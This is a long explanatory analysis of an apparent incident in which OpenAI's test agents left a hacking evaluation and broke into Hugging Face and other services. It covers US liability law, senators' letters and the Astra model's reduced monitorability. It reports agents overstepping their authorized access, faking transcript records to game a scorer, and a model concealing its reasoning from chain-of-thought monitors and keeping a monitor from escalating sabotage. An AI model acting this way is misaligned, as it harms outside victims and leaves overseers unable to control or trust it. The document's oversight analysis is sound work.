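Legal privilege is a better reason for caution. Courts generally hold that a company gives up the privilege if it voluntarily hands its lawyers' advice to the government, and then state officials and private plaintiffs can demand it too. A company that produces the same material under compulsion has a better chance of keeping the privilege. Companies willing to cooperate therefore sometimes ask a committee to subpoena them, which lawyers call a "friendly subpoena". OpenAI could have answered the factual questions by October 1 and told Hawley he would need a subpoena for anything its lawyers had written or CrowdStrike had prepared for them.

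## Who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a company?

American law treats software as a tool of whoever uses it, so the answer to Hawley's question, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?", has to be a person or a company rather than the AI agent. For the Hugging Face breach, the obvious candidate is OpenAI, which trained the agents, ran them and switched off the classifiers. OpenAI was probably negligent, but a criminal hacking charge looks weak, and Hugging Face might not be able to recover its costs.

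### Whose intent counts under the hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would produce something like an indictment with a confession attached. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports his remark and several lawyers' doubts about using the Act.

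Ohm's substitution adds a person who meant to break in, which the real case lacks. If an employee had written "This is arguably unauthorized" in an email, it would be damaging evidence. No court has decided what the same sentence proves when a model writes it, or how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. A prosecutor would therefore have to look for intent among OpenAI's staff, who wanted the agents to hack, but only ExploitGym's targets inside the test environment.

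Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI says its staff did not know about the intrusion until it was over. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

Three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr are more open to one. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a clause that punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a very capable model with its safeguards off and a restricted route to the internet could be reckless. But the clause still requires the access to be intentional, so recklessness alone isn't enough.

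The precedents they cite have the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had crashed computers across the early internet. He had written the program to get into machines he had no permission to use, though he hadn't meant to crash them. The security writer Bruce Schneier asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, how the breach differed from the Morris worm, since both were experiments that escaped the lab; the difference is that Morris released his worm on purpose.

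A better argument relies on repetition. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know its agents would behave this way. By July 7, people at OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. Knowing that something might happen again is not the same as intending it, but a court can treat "willful blindness" as knowledge. The Supreme Court defined willful blindness in 2011 as believing a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Nothing public shows that anyone at OpenAI deliberately avoided confirmation, though disconnecting a monitor on purpose might count.

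A recent ruling on AI agents doesn't settle the matter either. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, an appeals court found on August 5 that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's shopping agents, which were working for Amazon's customers, broke the Act by entering those customers' accounts. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) suggests that liability may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the other company's server. That reasoning would give OpenAI little protection, because its agents were not working for any Hugging Face user.

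The Act also lets victims sue, and Hugging Face's clean-up costs would count as a loss. Hugging Face would have to prove intentional access, as prosecutors would, but to a lower standard of proof. OpenAI's lawyers would surely point out that the Act bars civil suits over the negligent design of software.

### The California lawsuit

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first lawsuit over the breach on September 29, suing OpenAI in San Francisco (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on a California law that covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer. That wording is useful against a company whose software did the accessing.

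A California rule that took effect on January 1 also helps LASST. A defendant that developed or used an AI system cannot argue in the state's courts that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes OpenAI's most natural defense, but LASST still has to prove that somebody at OpenAI acted "knowingly". Its complaint alleges actual knowledge or willful blindness, so LASST faces the same difficulty as under the federal law.

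LASST's second problem is that the agents never touched its computers. California's hacking statute lets the owner of the machines or data sue, so LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the loss LASST claims is dozens of hours of staff time spent briefing regulators and the public. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted diverted staff time as a loss, provided the group had not spent it preparing the lawsuit.

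LASST wants an injunction rather than damages, so Hugging Face would receive no money if the suit succeeded. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he went ahead because "structural reasons" were keeping Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, from acting. He may have meant that Hugging Face is being sold to Nvidia, which has OpenAI as a big customer.

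### Negligence

Negligence fits the breach better because it doesn't require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to meet it, that this failure caused the intrusion, and that Hugging Face suffered a kind of damage the law compensates.

The warning signs of May and June make a fairly strong case that OpenAI fell short of reasonable care. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, warned the Senate that courts might excuse developers when a model's unexpected capabilities do harm, because nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI would struggle to use that excuse. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the ExploitGym paper, which had OpenAI researchers among its sixteen authors, came out on May 11. In its tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it got the other 90 through weaknesses other than the one specified.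 Exploiting a different weakness in the target is very different from attacking another company, but it showed that agents on this test wouldn't stick to the assigned route.

A plaintiff could probably prove causation too, since the intrusion would not have happened without the tests. OpenAI could blame Hugging Face's own security flaws, or the users who had left their credentials exposed, but California courts would normally reduce the damages rather than dismiss the case. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, draws a comparison with a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the car's software.

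Damage is probably the hardest element, and the kind of damage can determine whether the defendant owed a duty at all. Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and courts are reluctant to compensate someone who has only lost money. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents out of their homes, local businesses sued for lost income. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the gas company owed them no duty to guard against purely financial losses.

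Hugging Face's costs, such as staff time, forensic specialists and new credentials, look like purely financial losses. The company's best reply is that the agents took over its own machines, some of which it had to rebuild. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected a trespass claim over unwanted emails because they had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. Administrator-level control of several server clusters is much closer to damage than unwanted emails are. If California law applied, Hugging Face would probably overcome the objection that its losses are purely financial, but it would then have to prove how much it lost.

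Others might also sue. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* notes that the agents also got into accounts on four other services, though the owners of the two that the agents only read may have few losses to claim.

### Whether an unreleased model is a product

Someone injured by a defective product can often recover damages without proving that the maker was careless. Arnold complained in 2023 that courts had for years avoided deciding whether AI systems count as products. A federal judge in Florida has since let product liability claims go forward against the chatbot company Character.AI.

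Product liability wouldn't help much here, because it applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute something, and OpenAI never distributed IM1, which accounted for most of the attack. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but not in the unprotected form it was testing. Similarly, if a carmaker's test driver crashed a stripped-down prototype through a neighbor's wall, the neighbor would have a good claim based on how the car was driven, not on product liability.

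An older doctrine fits better, and under it courts hold people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, liable for the harm even if they were careful. But the doctrine covers physical harm from activities that stay dangerous however carefully people do them. A hacking test on a network with no outside connection would be fairly safe, so a judge might well blame the connection rather than the test.

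### California's AI safety law

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the breach didn't qualify, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

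The first reason is mostly right. Nobody was hurt, and the law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. But the definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That part excludes evaluations designed to bring out the deception, but ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking. Since some agents faked records in their transcripts, California could at least have asked OpenAI why it didn't think this part applied. OpenAI would answer that small fakes and a search for a test score don't show a higher risk of catastrophe, and it might be right.

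State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED he still considers the law strong. It is a reporting law that only the state attorney general can enforce, and it would not have made OpenAI pay Hugging Face.

### What Hawley has proposed

Hawley has wanted for years to settle liability for AI harms in court. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked at a May 2023 hearing where Altman testified (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*, 2023). He suggested a federal right to sue for individuals harmed by AI. Hugging Face can already sue in state court, so the value of such a right to the company would depend on whether Congress also wrote an easier standard to meet.

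The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025, would answer Arnold's question by statute. It classifies AI systems as products and makes developers liable when a "failure to exercise reasonable care" causes harm (quoted in Reason, 2025). But Hawley presented the bill as a way for parents and consumers to sue, and Hugging Face was neither a parent nor a customer of IM1. The company would have to persuade a court that the Act covers a model its maker had not released, and it would still have to prove carelessness, much as it would under ordinary negligence law.

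Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act the same month. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for dangers that include loss of control, and would bar companies from deploying a model unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The ban would not have stopped the July tests, because OpenAI was not deploying IM1. Government testers might have found out earlier how good these models were at breaking out, but they would have had to run the same sort of test, and would have needed a more secure sandbox than OpenAI's to do it safely.

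Neither bill has become law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill in mid-September 2026. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Durbin is retiring.

Hawley's newest bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, was plainly written with the breach in mind. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed it around the time of the September 30 hearing, and it would amend the hacking law. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless design". The Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a stricter version, in which developers face criminal and civil liability if they lack reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that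 their agent could hack.

OpenAI knew its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. Under the stricter wording, the case would therefore depend on whether the test environment was a reasonable safeguard, which would be hard to argue after the Artifactory takeover. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so under that wording Congress would be threatening people with prison for carelessness. Neither version could support criminal charges over what happened in July, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

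### The case against broader liability

Some critics think the existing hacking law already reaches too far. In *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), the digital rights group EFF calls the law's penalties too harsh and worries about security researchers, who also run hacking tools on purpose. Any new offense for people whose tools "could hack" would have to exempt them. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly that laws written in alarm about a new technology entrench big companies and replace old principles with brittle special rules. Ohm partly agrees. He told the senators that the common law was flexible enough to handle new situations, but he also urged them to make AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

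The more worrying objection is that liability would discourage testing. The public benefits from tests like ExploitGym without paying for them, but under strict liability a laboratory would pay for every escape, however careful it had been, and might run fewer tests. A negligence standard mostly avoids this problem, because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to lower a safeguard, along with the risk assessment and the approver's name, since this record can be a good defense. OpenAI would have benefited from such a record for its July restart.

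Liability might also discourage disclosure. After OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, Anthropic searched its own test transcripts and found that its models had broken into three organizations, two of which hadn't noticed. If Anthropic had expected a lawsuit over each break-in it found, its lawyers might have advised against the search.

This is a real drawback, but leaving liability vague hasn't produced reliable disclosure either. OpenAI said nothing about the German wiki until outsiders found it, even though no court had threatened it with damages over that. A better arrangement would require companies to report such incidents and would reduce the penalties for those that report quickly. Victims would still need to be able to claim their actual losses, or they would end up paying for the reduced penalties.

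## What other senators asked

Two Democrats also wrote to Altman. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut sent seven questions on September 9, the date of Hawley's letter, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote on September 10. Both cited the breach but were at least as worried about GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had released on September 3. Press accounts of Hawley's letter don't mention Astra.

### Blumenthal's seven questions

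Blumenthal gave OpenAI until September 24. He asked for:

1. a list and description of every incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment and did something unauthorized
2. a list of the websites and other channels the agents used to coordinate, and an explanation of how OpenAI failed to notice nearly 20,000 posts on public sites
3. whether OpenAI restricted what METR and Redwood could see, and why
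4. what OpenAI had done to find out whether technical changes in Astra would affect oversight of its agents and records of their reasoning
5. why OpenAI released Astra knowing that it was better at evading monitoring
6. when OpenAI learned that its agents might have used other sites, and why it didn't disclose this
7. when the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches, what it had done about them, and whether OpenAI had rejected or not carried out any of its recommendations.

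The two lists would probably be the most useful answers, because Blumenthal could check them against the sites that outside researchers had already found. It helps that he asked for both, because the agents on the German wiki had permission to be online. OpenAI could argue that they never escaped and leave them off the first list, but they would clearly belong on the second.

Some of Blumenthal's wording is weaker. In question 2 he assumes that OpenAI failed to notice the posts, but in question 6 he cites researchers who think it noticed by June and cut off access, so OpenAI could choose whichever premise suited it. He also asks when "OpenAI" became aware, which lets the company decide whose knowledge counts.

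METR's report had already answered much of question 3. But Blumenthal also asked whether the investigators had unrestricted access to the "orchestration and prompt logs", which record how OpenAI launched the agents and what it told them to do. Nobody has published the exact instructions, so he would have done better to ask for the logs themselves.

The last question is hard to answer with generalities because it calls for a yes or no: did the committee make a recommendation that OpenAI didn't follow? OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns. If its members had asked for better monitoring in June and managers had refused, that would strongly support Hawley's charge of recklessness. If the members first heard about the agents' behavior in late July, that would show only that the warnings hadn't reached the board.

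### Why less readable reasoning matters

METR's team could explain the July attack largely because the agents had written down their reasons. A server log can show that an agent used a stolen credential and downloaded a file, but not why. Only the agents' notes and chains of thought showed that they were mostly trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. Without that writing, it would also be much harder to distinguish an agent that knew it was out of bounds from one that had made a mistake.

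Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can work out what a model is doing. OpenAI disclosed on the day of Astra's release that monitorability had fallen. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical document on the model's safety, describes a group of tests in which one model performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what the first had done. The monitor did worse with Astra's chains of thought than with Sol's. It did better with Astra than with Sol when it saw only the actions, but generally worse when it saw both the actions and the chains of thought.

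Most of the drop occurred because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared long chains of similar length. It remained in two tests, where something in the test influenced Astra's answer but Astra gave a seemingly unrelated reason for it.

Astra also relies less on written reasoning. OpenAI found that it could complete many more tasks without any than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

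OpenAI measured control by giving models arbitrary rules for their chains of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra had to name an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still got the answer right, so an investigator could not tell from the transcript how it had reached that answer.

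This raises doubts about OpenAI's fixes after the breach, which relied heavily on software that reads chains of thought. The company has extended that monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, for both customers and staff. The software also checks Astra's actions, which makes it much more effective. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a simulated copy of its systems and hide it, a specialized monitor with access to everything missed almost none of the sabotage. But Astra sometimes kept the ordinary production monitor from rating the sabotage urgent enough to page the security team.

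OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so a long, difficult plan would probably leave traces. Simple misbehavior and later models are the greater worry. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI promises in the system card not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that its models behave well, but the card doesn't quantify the limit.

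### Was Blumenthal right about Astra?

Blumenthal was right that Astra is less monitorable, but he had less support for calling it "more prone to deception". OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitor also flagged milder deception less often for Astra. OpenAI said it released Astra despite the drop in monitorability because of this better behavior.

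That reason is weaker than it looks, because the flags came from a monitor, and monitors work less well on Astra. Some of the improvement could be due to misbehavior that the monitor missed, but probably not all of it, since the serious category includes actions such as deleting data, which a monitor can detect without reading any reasoning. Compared with earlier models, Astra also more often mentions that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence either way.

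The test most like the July breach came from the UK institute. It gave Astra hard, simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, so it might act differently if the setting were real. Still, the thirtyfold difference between the two wordings is a good reason to want to see the instructions OpenAI gave its agents in July.

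Question 4 concerns "recurrent depth", a design in which a model runs its data through the same layers several times before producing the next word. This lets it do more work without writing anything. OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that changes to the model's design don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That answers only part of the question, because Blumenthal also asked whether the design would leave future investigators with less to read. Astra could have that problem even if it had no control over its reasoning.

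### Van Hollen's demand

Van Hollen gave OpenAI only a week. According to Jiemian News, a Chinese outlet that summarized his letter, he wanted a reply by September 17 and asked OpenAI to explain publicly:

- what standard of risk it had applied in approving Astra for release
- whether it had evaluated the model with US government agencies
- whether similar incidents had occurred since the breach and the German wiki.

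He also told OpenAI to give technical information to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. The Associated Press story on ABC News describes this as a call for immediate access so the agencies could assess the risks of OpenAI's models themselves.

This could work better than sending everything to Congress. The agencies employ people who can test a model and are used to handling secrets, and NIST has tested OpenAI's models before under a voluntary agreement. But the agencies report to the president, so senators and the public might never learn what they found.

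The question about the standard of risk is a good one. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has published its reasons for thinking Astra is safe enough to release anyway, but on monitorability it relies on a judgment that better behavior makes up for the loss of monitorability. Van Hollen could reasonably ask how large a loss would have stopped the release.

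Van Hollen's last demand was the most drastic in the three letters. He wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it couldn't show that they could be monitored well enough to be safe. He couldn't enforce this, and OpenAI could reply that its monitoring was already good enough. Withdrawing a product also wouldn't have prevented the July breach, in which an unreleased model did most of the damage.

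### The three letters compared

| | Hawley | Blumenthal | Van Hollen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party and state | Republican, Missouri | Democrat, Connecticut | Democrat, Maryland |
| Date | September 9 | September 9 | September 10 |
| Main concern | What OpenAI's leaders knew and did about the breach | Other incidents, limits on outside investigators, Astra | Whether Astra is safe to offer to the public |
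| What he wants from OpenAI | Answers to 16 questions, internal communications and other documents | Answers to seven questions, including two lists and any rejected safety recommendations | A public explanation, and technical information for three federal agencies |
| Deadline | October 1 | September 24 | September 17 |
| Power behind it | Voluntary request, but he chairs a subcommittee that can issue subpoenas | Voluntary request, with no power to subpoena alone | Voluntary request, with no seat on the committee |

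All three senators asked about other incidents. Van Hollen asked only about those since the breach and the wiki, while Blumenthal set no time limit. Hawley and Blumenthal objected to the limits on METR and Redwood, and the two Democrats, Blumenthal and Van Hollen, objected to Astra's lower monitorability.

As far as press accounts show, only Hawley asked for internal communications and the reasoning of OpenAI's leaders, so only his letter is likely to establish who approved the July restart. Only Blumenthal asked about the safety committee, and only Van Hollen tried to get information to people who could test the models.

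The letters also differ in what OpenAI would risk by lying. Section 1001, the false-statements law, covers Hawley's subcommittee investigation but might not cover Blumenthal's letter, which he signed as an individual senator. Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which he chaired until January 2025. A Democratic majority could make him chairman again, with the power to issue subpoenas and have staff take depositions. Van Hollen's influence is over NIST, because he is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds it.

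### How bipartisan was it?

Concern about the breach is bipartisan, but the investigation is not. The Associated Press called the senators' letters "separate queries". Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of one Homeland Security subcommittee sent letters on Wednesday. That is true of Hawley and Blumenthal, who both sit on Hawley's subcommittee, but it could suggest that they acted together. Blumenthal's letter doesn't mention Hawley or his investigation. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, published by Blumenthal's office, names Hawley only as his partner on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

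The two men had worked together on AI before, so they could easily have written a joint letter. A letter signed by Hawley and Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, would have put more pressure on OpenAI. It would have suggested that Kim was unlikely to object to a subpoena and that the inquiry might outlast Hawley's chairmanship.

The separate letters had deadlines a week apart, which gave the senators one advantage. If they shared OpenAI's replies, Hawley's staff could read two sets of answers before his were due and look for contradictions. But OpenAI could also send all three senators the same general statement.

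House members had already made a bipartisan request. In a July 31 letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat, asked Altman for a briefing. They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the attack in real time. They also noted that safeguards that stop a model from helping hackers can stop it from helping people investigate a hack, a problem missing from Blumenthal's letter and from press accounts of the other two. They asked for no documents and set no deadline. A separate House group led by Greg Casar had asked for logs and had already complained that OpenAI's reply was inadequate.

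### Sanders's briefing and bill

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, tried to inform other senators rather than question OpenAI. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes a bipartisan session planned for September 16, at which three speakers would address senators for an hour. They were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI; Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI; and Ajeya Cotra of METR. Cotra had the closest connection to the Hugging Face case, as one of the three outside investigators. Senators could ask her what OpenAI had withheld from the investigators, though her team's agreement with the company might limit her answers.

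Sanders also wanted to stop some AI development. On September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra, he and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator set safety rules. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that companies that break the law could face forced dissolution, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

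The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office is most relevant to the breach where it describes a new agency. The agency would monitor the most advanced AI systems at every stage of their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks. Its oversight could cover a research model like IM1 while OpenAI was still testing it, which Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would not do. The breach is a good argument for supervising such tests, but the argument for a permanent ban depends on fears about systems far more capable than the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

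## Doubts about the investigation from left and right

Politicians and commentators directed most of their skepticism in September at the alarm surrounding the investigation. Hardly anyone argued that OpenAI shouldn't have to explain the breach. Some conservatives and progressives suspected that AI companies benefit from seeming dangerous. Others accepted the danger but doubted that a letter would do much about it. Much of Hawley's party also opposed the kind of regulation he wanted.

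### Is the danger manufactured?

Laidlaw (2026), writing in the conservative outlet Blaze Media on September 16, asked under the headline *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation*, "How much of the danger is real, and how much is manufactured?"

The breach was real, though Hawley may have exaggerated it a little. In Laidlaw's summary of the letter, more than 1,200 agents escaped from their testing zone and 700 breached Hugging Face. But METR counted 1,200 agents that used the message board, which they could do without leaving the test environment, and 700 that took part in the attack, whether or not they got in.

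OpenAI can't have staged the news either, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. METR's president, Chris Painter, also described the attack under oath at Hawley's September 30 hearing. He testified that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating and that the attack was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

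The extinction warnings that Hawley cited are easier to doubt. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), three Republican senators suggested that AI insiders were serving their own businesses. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted government rules to shut out new competitors. Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, businesses that asked him for regulation really wanted less competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

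Some on the left were suspicious too. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), an article in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast, rather than because of safety concerns.

Some evidence supports Cruz's theory. The Next Web reports that on the day Hawley wrote his letter, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. A company with a large legal department can comply with such rules more easily than a start-up.

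But the theory doesn't explain Jacob Coxon's warning, which he gave as he resigned from Anthropic. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's silence about the German wiki, although a company might be happy to advertise skilled hacking and still be embarrassed by spam.

Hawley would still have good grounds for investigating even if every extinction warning were self-serving. OpenAI might exaggerate how powerful its models are, but it gains little by admitting that its staff saw agents scanning its network and let the test continue.

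To support his concern, Hawley told Altman in the letter that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI", but that doesn't answer a critic who distrusts the experts. His liability proposal is a better reply to Cruz, since a company seeking protection would be unlikely to want to be easier to sue. If OpenAI supports licensing rules but fights liability, Cruz will look right about what the company wants. Internal messages from July about how to present the breach would be better evidence, and Hawley's request for internal communications may well cover them.

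### The word "rogue"

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames the breach on OpenAI's "lack of responsibility" and its neglect of basic engineering. She thinks talk of rogue machines misleads the public, and calls it a "convenient framing" because it excuses the company and makes its models look extremely powerful.

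Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, had a similar reaction to OpenAI's July announcement. He told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the framing might be meant to make people less clear about what AI can do.

Khlaaf is right that ordinary precautions would probably have prevented the attack. But the agents' behavior matters too, and an engineer who only fixed the server would miss that a few agents refused to take part while others saw that they were out of bounds and carried on.

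Hawley is open to this criticism because he often uses the word "rogue". He titled the September hearing "Rogue AI", and in his letter he asks who is liable when AI "goes rogue". But his conclusion is close to Khlaaf's. Liu quotes him as saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Roll Call quotes him as saying of AI agents that "they're a product", and that whoever makes one recklessly should be responsible for the damage.

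If OpenAI's defense against the LASST lawsuit relies on how surprising the agents' behavior was, Khlaaf's suspicion about the word's usefulness will have proved correct.

### Harms that are already here

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept) that the choice between an AI apocalypse and AI salvation "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines" while technology executives get rich. She criticizes the industry's leaders rather than Hawley, but his letter repeated the kind of warning she objects to.

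Hawley has spoken about data centers. He told Axios in January that higher electricity bills were "a real thing" for people already struggling with costs (*Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, 2026). In June he wrote an op-ed for The Free Press about jobs, data centers and safety. *Hawley Op-Ed* (Hawley, 2026), his office's announcement, lists six of his AI bills, on subjects that include job losses, personal data and product liability. None of them is mainly about military AI, so Lennard's criticism has more force on that subject.

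The breach is an existing harm with a real victim. Hawley's examples at the hearing were a hospital emergency room and a bank. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had pointed the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. In that case a person used AI as a tool, which is a different problem from agents leaving a test environment, but a disaster subcommittee could reasonably worry about such attacks.

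Wimbish and Dayen's article also included the line "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, partly supported this view in his testimony, naming state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices as possible routes to accountability. But he told Liu that relying on existing law would produce "a lot of confusing case law", and he would prefer a new statute.

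This objection applies more to Hawley's bills than to his investigation, which uses powers the Senate already has. If LASST wins an injunction under California's existing laws, Wimbish and Dayen will have a strong example. If the court dismisses the case because nobody at OpenAI knowingly caused the break-in, Hawley will have a better argument for changing the law.

### What a letter can get

The Next Web took the breach seriously but doubted Hawley's method. It pointed out that "sixteen questions and a deadline are not a subpoena" and that companies often respond to congressional letters with documents that don't answer the questions.

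OpenAI's August reply to House members was a recent example, and the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) made the same complaint about Anthropic's reply. Casar was in the minority and couldn't threaten much. Hawley could at least start the subpoena process, which gave OpenAI more reason to answer him properly.

Hawley's record suggests that a letter can add to the pressure on a company even if it doesn't produce useful documents. In September 2025, he asked OpenAI and four other companies for all their communications about chatbot policies, after parents testified that chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides. The next month he and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. A day later one of the five companies, Character.AI, said it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Lawsuits from parents probably influenced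 that decision more than Hawley's request did.

The Next Web still thought Hawley's involvement mattered, because a Republican chairman made the pressure bipartisan. It said bipartisan pressure is what has historically made American AI legislation possible.

Andy Ogles, a House Republican, had co-signed a request for a briefing in July, so it was wrong to suggest that the earlier pressure from Congress had all come from Democrats. Congress also has only a short history of bipartisan work on AI. The best example is probably the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, which Ted Cruz sponsored with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The victims of such images were easy to sympathize with, and the law required little of the companies that build AI models.

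Hawley's supporters could reply that a letter is the normal first step. The Next Web's doubt would prove justified if OpenAI mostly referred Hawley to its August report and he didn't press further. Even one previously unseen message from May or early July would be strong evidence against that doubt.

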